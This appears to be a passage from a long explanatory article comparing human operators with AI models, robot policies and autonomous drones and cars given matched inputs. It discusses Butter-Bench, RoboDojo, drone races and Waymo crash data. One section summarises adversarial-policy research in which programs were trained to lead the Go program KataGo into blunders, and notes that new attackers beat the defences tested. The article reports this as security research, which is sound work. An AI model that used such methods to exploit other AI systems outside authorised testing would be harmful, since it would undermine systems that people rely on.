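Raters should score human and machine runs with the same rubric, since people also drive at doors twice or forget where they were going. If operators repeat a failed action in 5% of runs and the policy does so in 40% on the same layouts, the experimenter has found a specific weakness to work on, even if the two success rates are equal.

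## What have comparisons with human operators found?

In the comparisons that came closest to giving people and software the same inputs, people succeeded far more often. But these studies either had very few human runs or did not make clear whether the operators saw more than the software did, so the causes of the gaps are less certain than their size suggests.

### Butter-Bench

*Butter-Bench*, published by Andon Labs in October 2025, has the strictest match between the inputs given to the robot and to human operators. Its robot was a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled machine with a stereo camera, a laser rangefinder and a tray, but no arms. A language model controlled it by choosing one tool at a time. The tools let it drive a set distance, turn by a set angle, wait, take a photo, view a map with a grid, travel to a point on the map, return to the charging dock, and exchange messages with people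 in the office. Each movement also produced pictures and an updated map.

The robot's own software planned the route to a chosen point and avoided obstacles, so the test measured planning and judgement but hardly measured steering.

Six language models attempted six tasks, five times each. Three people did the same tasks with the same tools through a web page, without knowing the tasks or the layout of the building in advance.

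| Task | Humans | Best model | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages near the exit | 100% | 100% | 63% |
| Say which package probably contains butter | 100% | 80% | 43% |
| Notice that the recipient has left the desk | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Wait until the recipient has taken the butter | 67% | 20% | 10% |
| Reach the kitchen in stages of at most four metres | 100% | 60% | 20% |
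| Do the whole delivery within 15 minutes | 100% | 40% | 27% |

People averaged 95% across all six tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model at 40%, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 at 37% and GPT-5 at 30%. Gemini ER 1.5, a version Google trained further for robotics, scored 27%.

The absent recipient is the clearest example of what human runs can add. The map showed where the person's desk was, but the person had moved. To succeed, the robot only had to notice this and then ask where the person was or keep looking. No model did so in any of its five runs, for a total of 30 failures. The human operators succeeded with the same tools, so the tools were good enough for a person. Without the human runs, a reader might suspect that a poor camera or a misleading map caused the failures.

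The results of the waiting task are less clear. The instruction was to deliver the butter and return to charge, with no mention of waiting for the recipient to take it. In one run, Grok 4 announced its delivery and left for the dock six seconds later. But people also failed a third of the time, and Andon Labs acknowledged that its communication set-up was difficult even for human operators. Without the human results, readers could easily have put all the blame on the models.

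### How much can three operators show?

*Butter-Bench* doesn't state how many runs each operator did. The percentages fit one run per operator and task, which would make 17 successes in 18 runs, or 94.4%. (Averaging the six rounded percentages in the table gives 94.5%, which rounds up to the published 95%.)

If so, each human score for a single task comes from three runs. Three successes out of three could come from a true success rate as low as about 37%. For the absent recipient, the gap between people and models is still probably real. If people and a given model were equally likely to succeed, and three of their eight combined runs succeeded, the chance that all three would be human runs is about 2%. All six models failed, which is further evidence of a real gap.

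On the waiting task, people succeeded in two of three runs, while each of the three best models succeeded in one of five. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this favourable to people over any one of those models 29% of the time. The paper also reports people's success rate inconsistently, as 67% in its table, 50% on tasks that depend on confirmation in its discussion of limitations, and 100% on social tasks in its conclusion.

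The overall gap is much more certain. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 12 of 30 runs, 54 percentage points below the operators' success rate, with a margin of error of about 20 points if the runs were independent. Runs by the same operator probably weren't. A correlation of 0.1 between them would make the 18 human runs equivalent to only 12 independent ones, but the margin would grow only to about 22 points.

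### Lucky successes and slow people

Some of the scores in the table overstate how well the models navigated. Claude Opus 4.1 reached the kitchen in 60% of its runs, but the researchers put this down to luck. The models kept choosing points on a straight line to the kitchen, regardless of the walls in between, and after several failed attempts the robot sometimes drifted around a corner and ended up within four metres of its destination. The researchers found this by looking at the routes, since neither the models' success rate nor the humans' would have shown it.

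The same model never named the package with the butter, although in one run it had picked out the right bag as a candidate. Trying to get a better view, it turned too far, overcorrected, and stopped because it was lost. The human score shows that the same commands allowed a good enough view. But the model failed at steering, and the task was supposed to test whether it could infer what was in the bag. The researchers also point out that looking for more information is usually sensible when one is unsure.

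*Butter-Bench* began as one long delivery task with the four-metre limit in force throughout. The models got stuck so early that the researchers couldn't observe how they handled the later steps. The researchers therefore split the delivery into separate tasks and kept the limit for only one of them. This was a reasonable way to learn more about the models, but it made the overall gap depend on how the work was divided. In the original version, the models might have scored close to zero.

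The models were faster than people, which the researchers expected because they had designed the interface for language models. The times come only from successful runs, so the task with the absent recipient can have no model time. Speed also contributed to Grok 4's failed delivery, where the correct action was to wait.

### How close was the match?

People and models had the same tools, and in the full delivery task both could get answers to at most ten questions. The remaining differences mostly favoured people. The researchers cleared each model's memory between tasks, but operators kept theirs. If each operator did all six tasks, as seems likely from the numbers, she already knew her way around by the second one. The models also had the map, which reduces this advantage.

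Human operators also had the advantage of general knowledge. A person would have known that a wheeled robot can't safely drive down stairs. During testing, a model drove the robot down some stairs and stopped doing so only after the researchers explained that the robot had wheels. In another incident, a model tried to warn the staff about stairs, moved closer to take a picture, and drove off the edge.

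An accident shows why testers need to check whether a failed task was possible. In an early version of the set-up, the charging dock stopped working while the robot's battery was running down. Claude Sonnet 3.5 repeatedly tried to dock, and its output turned into pages of mock error messages and jokes about an existential crisis, which attracted a lot of attention. Its early replies had recommended that somebody check the dock, but the only response was the same instruction to dock again. The episode isn't evidence that a person would have succeeded, because a human operator in that position could have responded more sensibly but couldn't have charged the robot either.

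*Butter-Bench* also can't show how much a disturbance lowers performance. The absent recipient is a disturbance in the sense used here, because the map no longer matches the office. But the benchmark had no otherwise identical task with the recipient at the desk, so nobody can calculate an excess drop. The models might have failed because the person had moved, or because they wouldn't have checked for a person in either case.

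The machine scores, including the 40%, date from October 2025, and the companies behind these models have released stronger ones in the year since. The human score will go out of date more slowly, so if Andon Labs kept the tasks and the building unchanged, it could test new models against the same 18 runs, much as Zillich proposed to reuse his operators' recordings. It would be better to add more operators to the human baseline before doing so.

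### Children and online workers in simulators

Two older studies let people move through a simulated world with a first-person view. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) compared 52 children aged six to ten with 30 software agents from a competition. The tests came from research on animal intelligence and involved finding food in a small arena.

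Children and agents did about equally well on basic navigation, but the children were clearly better at taking detours and keeping track of food that had gone out of sight. Basic navigation is much like a clean condition here. Both groups could steer well enough to reach visible food, so the controls are unlikely to explain the gap on the harder tests. Both groups did badly when they had to use a tool. Without the children's scores, this would have looked like a weakness specific to software.

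In *Habitat-Web*, Ramrakhya, Undersander and colleagues (2022) used human operators mainly to provide demonstrations for training. Online workers steered a virtual robot through a web browser, producing 80,000 recordings of searches for objects and 12,000 of moving objects from one place to another. On the second task, policies that learned by trial and error had a 0% success rate when the objects were in new places. Policies that imitated 9,500 of the human recordings succeeded about 18% of the time.

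The human recordings showed that the task was possible despite the score of 0%, and they also provided the examples the policies needed. A 2023 follow-up, *PIRLNav*, first trained a policy on human recordings and then improved it by trial and error, raising its success rate at finding objects to 65%.

### RoboDojo in simulation

The largest recent comparison, *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tested 30 policies on 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Three experts did the same tasks with virtual-reality controllers, under the same success criteria and time limits. The results are from 3 July 2026, and the organisers continue to update their leaderboard.

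| Type of task | Best policy | Human experts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks, half of them in changed scenes | 9.3% | 87.8% | 78.5 points |
| Precise movements | 12.0% | 64.0% | 52.0 points |
| Long sequences of steps | 14.9% | 74.3% | 59.3 points |
| Tasks that require memory | 12.1% | 74.3% | 62.2 points |
| New instructions | 1.7% | 79.8% | 78.1 points |

No policy was best at everything. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA had the highest average across the five types, 8.8%, compared with 76.0% for the experts.

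MolmoAct2 succeeded in 80.3% of the uninterrupted runs in LIBERO-MAX, but averaged 0.4% in RoboDojo. The human experts' runs show that most of the RoboDojo tasks were possible, at least for someone with the experts' view and controls. Without those runs, a reader could reasonably wonder whether the tasks could be done.

But the human runs can't rule out a fault in the software connecting a policy to the simulator. The experts moved handheld controllers, and a motion-planning program turned these movements into joint movements, while each policy used its own adapter. If an adapter scaled the commands wrongly, its policy would fail, but the experts' runs would be unaffected. The same question came up with ROBOGATE, where every model failed every time. In RoboDojo the best policies sometimes succeed, so this kind of fault can't be making every policy fail every time.

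Chen and colleagues describe how the experts controlled the robot but not what they saw. The policies used cameras fixed to the robot's head and two wrists. If the experts wore headsets that let them look around the scene in three dimensions, they had better information about depth and hidden objects than any policy did. Until it is clear what the experts saw, the result is best treated as a body-matched baseline.

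The experts weren't typical users either, since each had more than 1,000 hours of practice with simulated robots and had helped to build the benchmark's training data. Their experience doesn't make their scores less useful as evidence of what the robot can do. The policies had also trained on 100 demonstrations of each task.

The tasks with new instructions are an exception, because the training data contained no demonstrations of them. In one, the robot completes an equation by choosing the missing number or symbol. In another, it must pick an object from a conveyor belt after seeing a picture of it. The experts did better on these tasks than on the precise ones, and the policies did much worse. A policy could not learn arithmetic from a few thousand recordings of arms moving blocks, so the whole gap should not be attributed to poor control.

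People failed in 36% of runs on the precise tasks, but that figure isn't necessarily the robot's limit. One of these tasks is to fasten screws into nuts of the same colour, and a program produced its training demonstrations, so the simulated arms can evidently do it. The experts may have struggled with the controllers or the lack of touch. The simulator may also have contributed, because RoboDojo runs on PhysX, the same engine that threw the can out of the basket in RoboTwin. Nobody has published an audit of the human runs.

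### Changed scenes

RoboDojo also tests robustness. For 12 of the tasks, each policy did half of its runs in the standard scene and half in scenes with different lighting, backgrounds and objects, and with up to 25 irrelevant items on the table. Chen and colleagues report the results as scores out of 100, with credit for partly completed tasks.

| Policy | Standard scene | Changed scene | Points lost | Share lost |
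|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA | 22.0 | 1.6 | 20.4 | 93% |
| Spatial Forcing | 21.3 | 7.0 | 14.3 | 67% |
| π0.5 | 20.9 | 5.8 | 15.1 | 72% |

We can see these losses without human runs, but we can't tell from the machine scores whether the changed scenes became too cluttered or too dark for anyone to work in.

The experts' results for the two kinds of scene aren't published separately, only their combined score of 90.05. Even so, that number limits how much they can have lost. Suppose half of their runs were in changed scenes, as with the policies. Their standard score can't have been above 100, so their score in the changed scenes must have been at least:

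2 × 90.05 − 100 = 80.1

The experts therefore lost at most 19.9 points, or about 20% of their standard score, while the three policies lost between 67% and 93% of theirs. Clutter and lighting may have made the tasks harder for everyone, but that can't explain most of the policies' losses unless having a better view protected the experts.

The excess drop gives a much weaker result. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA lost 20.4 points, only half a point more than the most that the experts could have lost. Spatial Forcing lost 14.3, so its excess drop could even be negative. Like SmolVLA in LIBERO-MAX, the policies had few points to lose, so the share lost is more informative here. (If the experts did all their runs in the standard scene, neither comparison is possible, and the paper doesn't give the split.)

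Spatial Forcing, a version of π0.5 with additional training to represent space in three dimensions, kept a slightly larger share of its score than the original did. To find out how much of the remaining loss was avoidable, an experimenter could give an expert only the three camera pictures in both kinds of scene. This small addition to RoboDojo would turn its human results into a same-input baseline.

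### RoboDojo on physical robots

Chen and colleagues also tested ten policies on 18 physical tasks, six on each of three two-armed robot models. Each policy had ten attempts per task. To keep the conditions equal, the staff used an enclosure with fixed lamps and curtains. Before each run, they overlaid a transparent picture of the correct starting layout on the live camera image and moved the objects until the two matched. Three people then scored the video of each run without knowing which policy it showed.

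The best policy, π0.5, succeeded in 23 of 180 runs (12.8%). Human operators controlling the robots remotely succeeded in 100% of runs on every task with every robot.

For this part, the operators moved a second set of arms by hand, and the robot's arms copied the movement. People normally do this while standing near the robot and looking straight at the table. The description of the human runs doesn't mention any limit on what the operators could see, so it is safest to treat this too as a body-matched baseline, which is evidence about the hardware but not the cameras.

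Even this limited evidence is useful for tasks that every policy failed. On the published leaderboard, no policy completed a single run on six of the 18 tasks, including plugging in a charger, hanging up mugs and putting the cap on a pen. The human runs are the best evidence that the robot could do these tasks. By contrast, one policy stacked bowls in 70% of its runs, which proves that the task is possible with the policy's own inputs, so the human score only shows how much room for improvement remains.

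The perfect human record partly reflects the test's design. The operators each had more than 1,500 hours of experience with physical robots and had helped to record the demonstrations. The time limit was 1.5 times the 90th-percentile length of those demonstrations, and reviewers had already removed recordings in which the task failed or the operator hesitated too much. The operators were therefore unlikely to run out of time. This doesn't make the comparison unfair, because the policies had the same limit, but a novice might have scored well below 100%.

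Ten runs per task is also a small sample. When the researchers repeated the whole physical test of π0.5 three times, the standard deviation of its overall success rate was about one percentage point, but on the task of putting something in a safe it was 23 points. The overall gap of 87 points is therefore reliable, but a 20-point difference between two policies on one task could easily be chance.

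People scored 100% on the physical tasks and 76% in simulation, while π0.5 scored 12.8% and 6.9%. The tasks were not the same, so these scores are weak evidence about how simulators differ from reality. They do suggest caution about using the simulated human score as a standard, because virtual-reality controllers may be a worse way to move these arms than a second pair of arms. TeleOpBench found that the choice of device alone can halve an operator's success rate.

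The videos showed several policies making jerky movements or repeating an action that had no effect, which neither success rate captured. One policy, DM0, moved so erratically that staff had to watch it closely in case it damaged the robot. In the simulated tasks, many policies failed to line up a key with its lock and then tried to insert it anyway. An operator who saw the key in the wrong place would presumably correct it first. Counting how often the experts and the policies continued after such a mistake would measure that difference directly.

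### A proposed test for humanoid robots

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) may provide the next large set of human and machine scores. Its *Humanoid Robot Baseline Performance Benchmark* proposes a small set of movement and handling tasks that represent the minimum to expect of a humanoid robot. Most of the tasks come from test methods that NIST had already standardised. The agency designed the tests for the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition run by the US military's research agency, in 2013 and 2014. It considers the competition the last rigorous comparison of humanoid robots' performance.

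According to The Robot Report's *NIST proposes a baseline performance benchmark for humanoid robots* (May 2026), the planned test would allow teleoperation and score autonomy separately. Separate scores would prevent a company from presenting a remotely controlled robot as autonomous, which is hard to detect in a promotional video.

It could also produce body-matched baselines for many robots at little extra cost, or same-input baselines if the operators worked only from the robots' own sensor feeds. But each team would have to run the same robot both autonomously and by teleoperation. If some companies enter only teleoperated robots and others only autonomous ones, the gap between their scores will mostly reflect differences between the machines.

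## Can a machine beat people on the same inputs and still be less robust?

A machine can beat people under normal conditions and still have its performance drop more than theirs when something changes. Drone racing is the best place to look for this in real robots, because human pilots already work much like the operators in a same-input test. They steer a small four-rotor drone through gates while wearing goggles that show live video from its camera. The evidence from racing is mixed. Most races tested speed rather than robustness, and in one experiment the human pilot's results suffered more than the machine's.

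### Swift against three champions

In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) described races between their autonomous drone, Swift, and three human champions. Each race was three laps of a 75-metre course with seven gates. All the drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion, and the pilots had a week to practise on the course.

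Swift won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. Its fastest race was half a second quicker than the best human time. Of its ten losses, four happened because it hit the other drone, four because it hit a gate and only two because it was slower.

The inputs were similar but not identical.

| | Swift | Human pilots |
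|---|---|---|
| Camera | 30 frames per second | 120 frames per second |
| Motion sensor | Yes | No |
| Average delay between sensing and acting | 40 ms | 220 ms |
| Commands | Total thrust and turning rates | The same |

Swift's motion sensor measured the drone's acceleration and rotation, which a pilot standing on the ground can't feel. Swift also had a map of the gates, while the pilots had to learn the course by flying it. But the pilots saw four times as many pictures per second, so a pilot's success doesn't prove that software could do at least as well with Swift's sensors.

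Kaufmann and colleagues considered the pilots more robust than Swift in two ways. A pilot can crash at full speed and still finish the course if the drone works, but Swift was not trained to recover from a crash. Pilots also cope with changes in lighting, whereas Swift's vision software could fail if the course didn't look as it did in training.

These are informed observations, but the researchers didn't count recoveries or hold races under changed lighting. They did test Swift's controller in simulation with noisy position estimates and more realistic aerodynamics. It still completed laps when three other control methods couldn't finish one, but no people flew under those conditions.

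### The same pilot in two arenas

In *On Your Own*, Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues (2025) compared another autonomous drone with the same champion, Minchan Kim, in two places. The first was the arena where they had developed their software, with a motion-capture system that tracks a drone's exact position using cameras on the walls. The second was a hangar without such a system, where sunlight came through the windows and they had a less accurate map of the gates.

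Kim's drone carried lead-filled copies of the autonomous drone's computer and camera, so both drones had the same weight and balance. The figures below are for the autonomous drone flying with only its own sensors.

| Place | Machine, average lap | Kim, average lap | Machine crashes | Kim's crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 4.65 s | 4.71 s | 0 in 6 laps | 5 in 196 laps |
| Hangar | 6.02 s | 5.80 s | 4 in 45 laps | 2 in 63 laps |

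The machine went from slightly faster than Kim in the arena to slightly slower in the hangar, as one would expect if the new surroundings affected it more. But the hangar also had a different course, without the hairpin turn that had limited the machine in the arena. The researchers had also adjusted the vision software using pictures of the hangar, so it was already tuned to the lighting there. To test whether the new surroundings affected the machine more than they affected Kim, both places would need the same course.

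The machine flew six laps in the arena without a crash, which is too few to show the clear reliability advantage that Bosello and colleagues saw. At Kim's crash rate, a pilot would have about an 86% chance of doing the same. Adding the 21 laps that the machine flew with help from motion capture, also without a crash, lowers that chance to about 50%.

The hangar races provide some direct evidence about recovery. Three of the machine's four crashes were collisions with Kim's drone, and Kim recovered from two of those collisions. That fits what Kaufmann and colleagues reported about human pilots, but three collisions are very few, and the two drones may not have been hit equally hard.

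### Abu Dhabi, 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, an autonomous drone from Delft University of Technology won a knockout tournament against human pilots in Abu Dhabi. Its sensory input was closer to a pilot's than Swift's was. The rules allowed one forward-facing camera and a motion sensor, a restriction that *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes as intentional.

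In *MonoRace*, Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) report that their drone flew two laps through 11 gates in 17.18 seconds in the quarter-final and 16.59 in the semi-final. Neither opponent recorded a finishing time, and no finishing time is given for either side in the final. The best human time in the published results was 19.14 seconds, so the drone was clearly fast, but three heats are too few to tell us much about how reliable it was. Two other autonomous drones recorded no time in their quarter-finals and lost to human pilots.

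The Delft team used the fastest of its several controllers in the final. Its most reliable controller took about 23 seconds to complete the course and succeeded in 88.4% of 43 flights. Another, which took about 17 seconds, succeeded in five of seven flights. A team may reasonably accept more crashes to win a race, so the winning machine needn't be the most robust one available.

The team also got some unplanned robustness tests when a loose camera cable damaged between 8% and 75% of the pictures in each of ten flights. The drone completed the course with half of its pictures damaged. In the flight with 75% damaged, it flew more than 25 metres without a valid picture and passed one gate before hitting the next.

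Another problem was that sharp turns pushed the accelerometer past its 16 g limit, which made its readings faulty. With these readings, the 17-second controller crashed in two of four flights. The team then changed the software to use predicted accelerations whenever the readings looked wrong, and the controller completed its three remaining flights.

Nobody gave the human pilots equally damaged video. They might have done worse with it than the drone, because the drone had a map of the gates and could use its motion sensor to track its position between good pictures. (Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* reports that it had no preloaded map, but Bahnam and colleagues describe how the software used one.) The Delft team expected people to do better than the drone with gates of another shape, since its software looked for rectangles, but the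 team didn't test that either.

Kim won the next competition, in January 2026. He beat a drone from the Technology Innovation Institute, where Bosello and colleagues work, by five races to four. In the last race, the drone hit a gate and couldn't recover. In *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026), Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher at the institute, said that recovery was the difference between Kim and the machine. She added that unfamiliar lighting could affect the camera, and that disturbance from a nearby drone could affect the sensors and make the machine lose control.

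According to ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), a press release from the organisers, the sensor rules enabled a "direct, like-for-like comparison" between people and machines. That claim is too strong, because the pilots still had no motion sensor and the release doesn't mention delays. The 5–4 score is also the closest possible in a best-of-nine match. The deciding crash is a good example of the recovery problem, but the organisers didn't vary the lighting or any other condition to see whose performance would drop more.

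### A race in which the human lost more

Other drones on the course are also a disturbance, and in one experiment they hurt the human pilot's performance more than the machine's. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, raced autonomous drones against Schaepper, one of Swift's earlier opponents. They measured how much of the three-lap race each drone completed before crashing.

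| Race | Machine | Schaepper |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 100% | 100% |
| One machine and Schaepper | 100% | 53.3% |
| Three machines and Schaepper | 91.7% | 58.3% |

With one opponent, Schaepper's figure fell by 46.7 percentage points and the machine's didn't fall, so the excess drop was negative. But their inputs were very different, because a motion-capture system gave the machine the position and speed of every other drone, including those behind it, while Schaepper had only the usual video. He also flew only five races against one machine and four races against three machines.

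Schaepper's goal may also have affected his result. Geles and colleagues report that he was usually behind and took growing risks to catch up. Such risks can be sensible for a pilot who wants to win, even though they lower the share of the race he completes. Researchers should therefore tell the pilot beforehand whether to aim to win or to finish.

The same researchers found a clearer case of hidden fragility when they compared machines with each other in simulation. Policies trained alone averaged 4.93 seconds per lap and those trained against varied opponents averaged 4.96, so the solo-trained policies would look slightly better in a time trial. But when four copies of a solo-trained policy raced together, the chance of a collision at the first gate was 85%. Averaged over races with one to eight drones, the solo-trained policies crashed 78% of the time and those trained against opponents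 crashed 23% of the time.

### Equal information in Go

Differences between sensors complicate all the drone results. The board game Go doesn't have this problem, because both players see the whole board. They also take turns, so quick reactions don't decide the game.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs specifically to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. Their programs won more than 97% of games by leading KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. Human experts could learn the method and use it to beat superhuman Go programs consistently without help from a computer. The method also worked against other strong Go programs that the attacking programs hadn't trained against.

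Wang and colleagues found that KataGo's central weakness remained even after training on games against the attackers, the obvious defence. Tom Tseng, a co-author, and others tested further defences in 2024. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them.

These Go results show that a machine can beat the best people in ordinary games and still have a weakness that missing information can't explain. Testing it only in ordinary games may never reveal that weakness. The results don't show how often a robot will fail, because Go involves no cameras, motors or slippery floors.

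This matters for how testers choose disturbances. Random obstacles are like ordinary opponents, whereas a program that searches the simulator for layouts that defeat a policy is more like Wang's attackers. But that search targets the machine, so Firestone's point about who chooses the test applies too. A similar search for layouts that defeat people might produce just as many failures.

### How speed confuses the comparison

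A machine can beat a person by reacting sooner, even if its judgement is no better. At 22 metres per second, roughly the top speed in the Swift races, a drone travels 0.9 metres during Swift's 40-millisecond reaction time and 4.8 metres during a human pilot's 220 milliseconds, so the pilot starts correcting for a gust almost four metres later. Swift also took off 120 milliseconds before the human pilots on average, which gave it a small lead before either had to make a difficult decision.

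The same difference can make people look less robust than they are. A pilot may see in the video that a gate has fallen and know how to avoid it, but still hit it because he can't act quickly enough to turn away.

DeepMind addressed the question of speed with software that plays Capture the Flag in the video game *Quake III Arena*, where two teams move through a maze and try to take each other's flag. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018) reports that the software players received only the pixels on the screen and the game points, and won more often than strong human players. In the version published in 2019, the researchers also trained software players with a built-in reaction delay similar to a person's. These players still did better than strong human players, so faster reactions can't have been the only reason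 for the software's success.

The policy has to be trained with the delay so that it can learn to allow for it. If an experimenter adds 180 milliseconds to a policy that has always acted within 40, the policy may fail because the delay is unfamiliar, much as the lane-keeping program did when its video arrived late. Even after such training, equal delays remove only the software's advantage in reaction time. It may still aim more precisely or send commands more often.

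The other way to separate speed from judgement is to give people more time. This requires a simulator, because a real drone can't pause in mid-turn. If the simulator runs at 18% of normal speed, a pilot's 220-millisecond delay takes up only 40 milliseconds of simulated time, the same as Swift's. But the pilot also gets more time to think, so success in slow motion doesn't show what is possible at full speed.

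### Measuring drops at two speeds

A fair test should therefore compare the machine's and people's scores without a disturbance and how much each score drops under one, both at full speed and in slow motion. The success rates below are invented for a simulated drone race in which the lighting changes.

| Speed | Machine, clean | Machine, new lighting | Human, clean | Human, new lighting | Excess drop |
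|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 95% | 50% | 80% | 70% | 35 points |
| Slowed | 95% | 50% | 96% | 92% | 41 points |

At full speed, the machine is 15 points ahead in the clean condition and 20 points behind in the new lighting. People catch up in the clean condition when the simulator is slowed, so they were probably behind because they had too little time. The machine does poorly in the new lighting at both speeds. If the extra computing time had raised its score there to 90%, it would have made sense for the engineers to try faster hardware or a smaller network before collecting pictures in different lighting.

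If people had succeeded in only 30% of full-speed runs in the new lighting but 92% of slow-motion runs, their results would no longer show that the machine's 50% was poor for racing speed. The slow-motion runs would still show that the video contained enough information to fly the course.

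## What can such a test say about robots and vehicles in service?

A same-input test can show that a robot or vehicle fails in situations that people can handle with the same sensor data, but it can't show that the machine is safe in service. The worst failures are too rare to turn up in a few hundred hours of testing, and a robotaxi's passengers depend on maps, remote staff and maintenance as well as the driving software.

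### Rare failures

Suppose a policy completes n independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%, which is about 3/n for large n.

At 30 mph, 300 hours of simulated driving cover 9,000 miles. If each mile counts as one run and the car never fails, its failure rate could still be as high as 3/9,000, or one failure in 3,000 miles. American roads have about one death per 100 million miles. Testers would need 300 million miles without a death, or 10 million hours at 30 mph, to show with the same confidence that a car does no worse. A computer can run thousands of simulated cars at once, but a human operator can steer only one at normal speed, so she would need more than 1,100 years of driving day and night to provide the matching human score.

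The figure for road deaths comes from Alyssa Vance's blog post *Humans are very reliable agents* (2022), which asks why self-driving cars had taken so much longer than progress in language and image software suggested. Vance argues that benchmarks measure average performance, while a car has to match people's worst-case performance. The best models get about 99.9% right on a standard test of reading handwritten digits, and the test has only 10,000 images, too few to measure accuracy much beyond that. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, one death per 100 million miles is one fatal mistake in ten billion decisions.

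Readers of the post disputed this estimate. One wrote that a driver doesn't make 100 life-or-death decisions per mile, because a later decision can correct most mistakes. Others pointed out that engineers have designed roads and cars to tolerate human error, and that the death rate includes drunk and tired drivers. These are good objections to the figure of one in ten billion, but the death rate per mile doesn't depend on how decisions are counted. The point about drunk and tired drivers also applies to same-input tests, because operators who are sober, rested and aware of being watched will set a higher standard than the drivers in the crash statistics.

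Testers can learn more from each hour by simulating only rare situations. Suppose a car meets a loading school bus once every 1,000 miles (an invented figure). If it handles 300 simulated school buses without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1% per bus, or one failure in 100,000 miles. At two minutes per bus, that takes ten hours instead of 300, and a few operators could do the same runs. But the calculation requires a good estimate of how often cars meet loading school buses, and it doesn't cover other kinds of failure.

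### What crash records show

Since Vance wrote, driverless taxis have driven far enough for researchers to compare their crash rates with people's. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) examined 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars. They reported 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human benchmarks would predict, with a confidence interval from 87% to 99%. The study appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, but the researchers work for Waymo, as The Autopian's *Waymo Report Suggests Automated Vehicles Are Better At Avoiding Crashes Than Humans* points out.

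*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, came to a similar conclusion. It has not yet been peer-reviewed. Until June 2025, companies had to report even tiny scrapes by automated cars to the federal government, whereas people often don't report their crashes to anyone. The researchers therefore read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They judged that this was the case for about 22% of them.

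Only Waymo publishes the mileage needed to calculate a rate. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas. With only 64 crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 75%. The rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven much less.

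The comparison excluded freeways for both Waymo and human drivers, because Waymo didn't use them without a driver at the time. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen on freeways, and that driverless cars often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated the effect of empty cars. Someone was hurt in 28% of the serious driverless crashes in the sample, compared with 66% of the human-driven ones. Among driverless crashes with someone in the car, the share was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the apparent difference.

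Jang also found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the car in front. The study covers every company that has to file reports, but it compares types of crash, so it can't show how often crashes happen.

Deaths are still too rare for a firm conclusion. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the reports for 2021 to 2024, but human drivers would average only half a death over 50 million miles at the national rate. A fleet no safer than human drivers would therefore have had about a 61% chance of the same result. Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Human drivers would average only two deaths over that distance.

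The crash records are good evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer everyday crashes than human drivers do on the same city streets, which no same-input test could show. But unlike crash records, a same-input test can show which of the remaining crashes the software could have avoided with the sensor data it had.

### From the simulator to the street

The performance gap between people and a policy in a simulator may be larger or smaller on a real road. A policy trained on real camera pictures may fail to recognise a badly drawn school bus that people recognise easily, because they have seen toy and cartoon buses. The simulator would then make the policy look worse than it is. A policy trained in the simulator could match the human operators there and then fail on a real street, where the light and road surface differ from its training data but are familiar to the operators. Faults in the simulator,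 such as the contact errors in RoboTwin, can also affect people and policies differently.

The remedy is to repeat some of the simulated cases on a closed track, with the same vehicle, the same sensors and an operator who sees only the sensors' output. If a parked truck that hides the road causes a gap of 50 points in the simulator and 45 on the track, the simulator is probably adequate for testing cases where the road is hidden, though it may still be useless for testing rain.

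### Software updates

A test result applies to the software version tested, and Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how quickly such a result can go out of date. Drivers in the US generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing. Waymo described what went wrong in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

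Waymo had already designed its cars to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles when, on 20 August 2025, it released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. As a result, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were blocking it and drove on while its lights were still flashing. The fault appeared only with this release, so a car could have passed a school-bus test in July and failed the same test in September.

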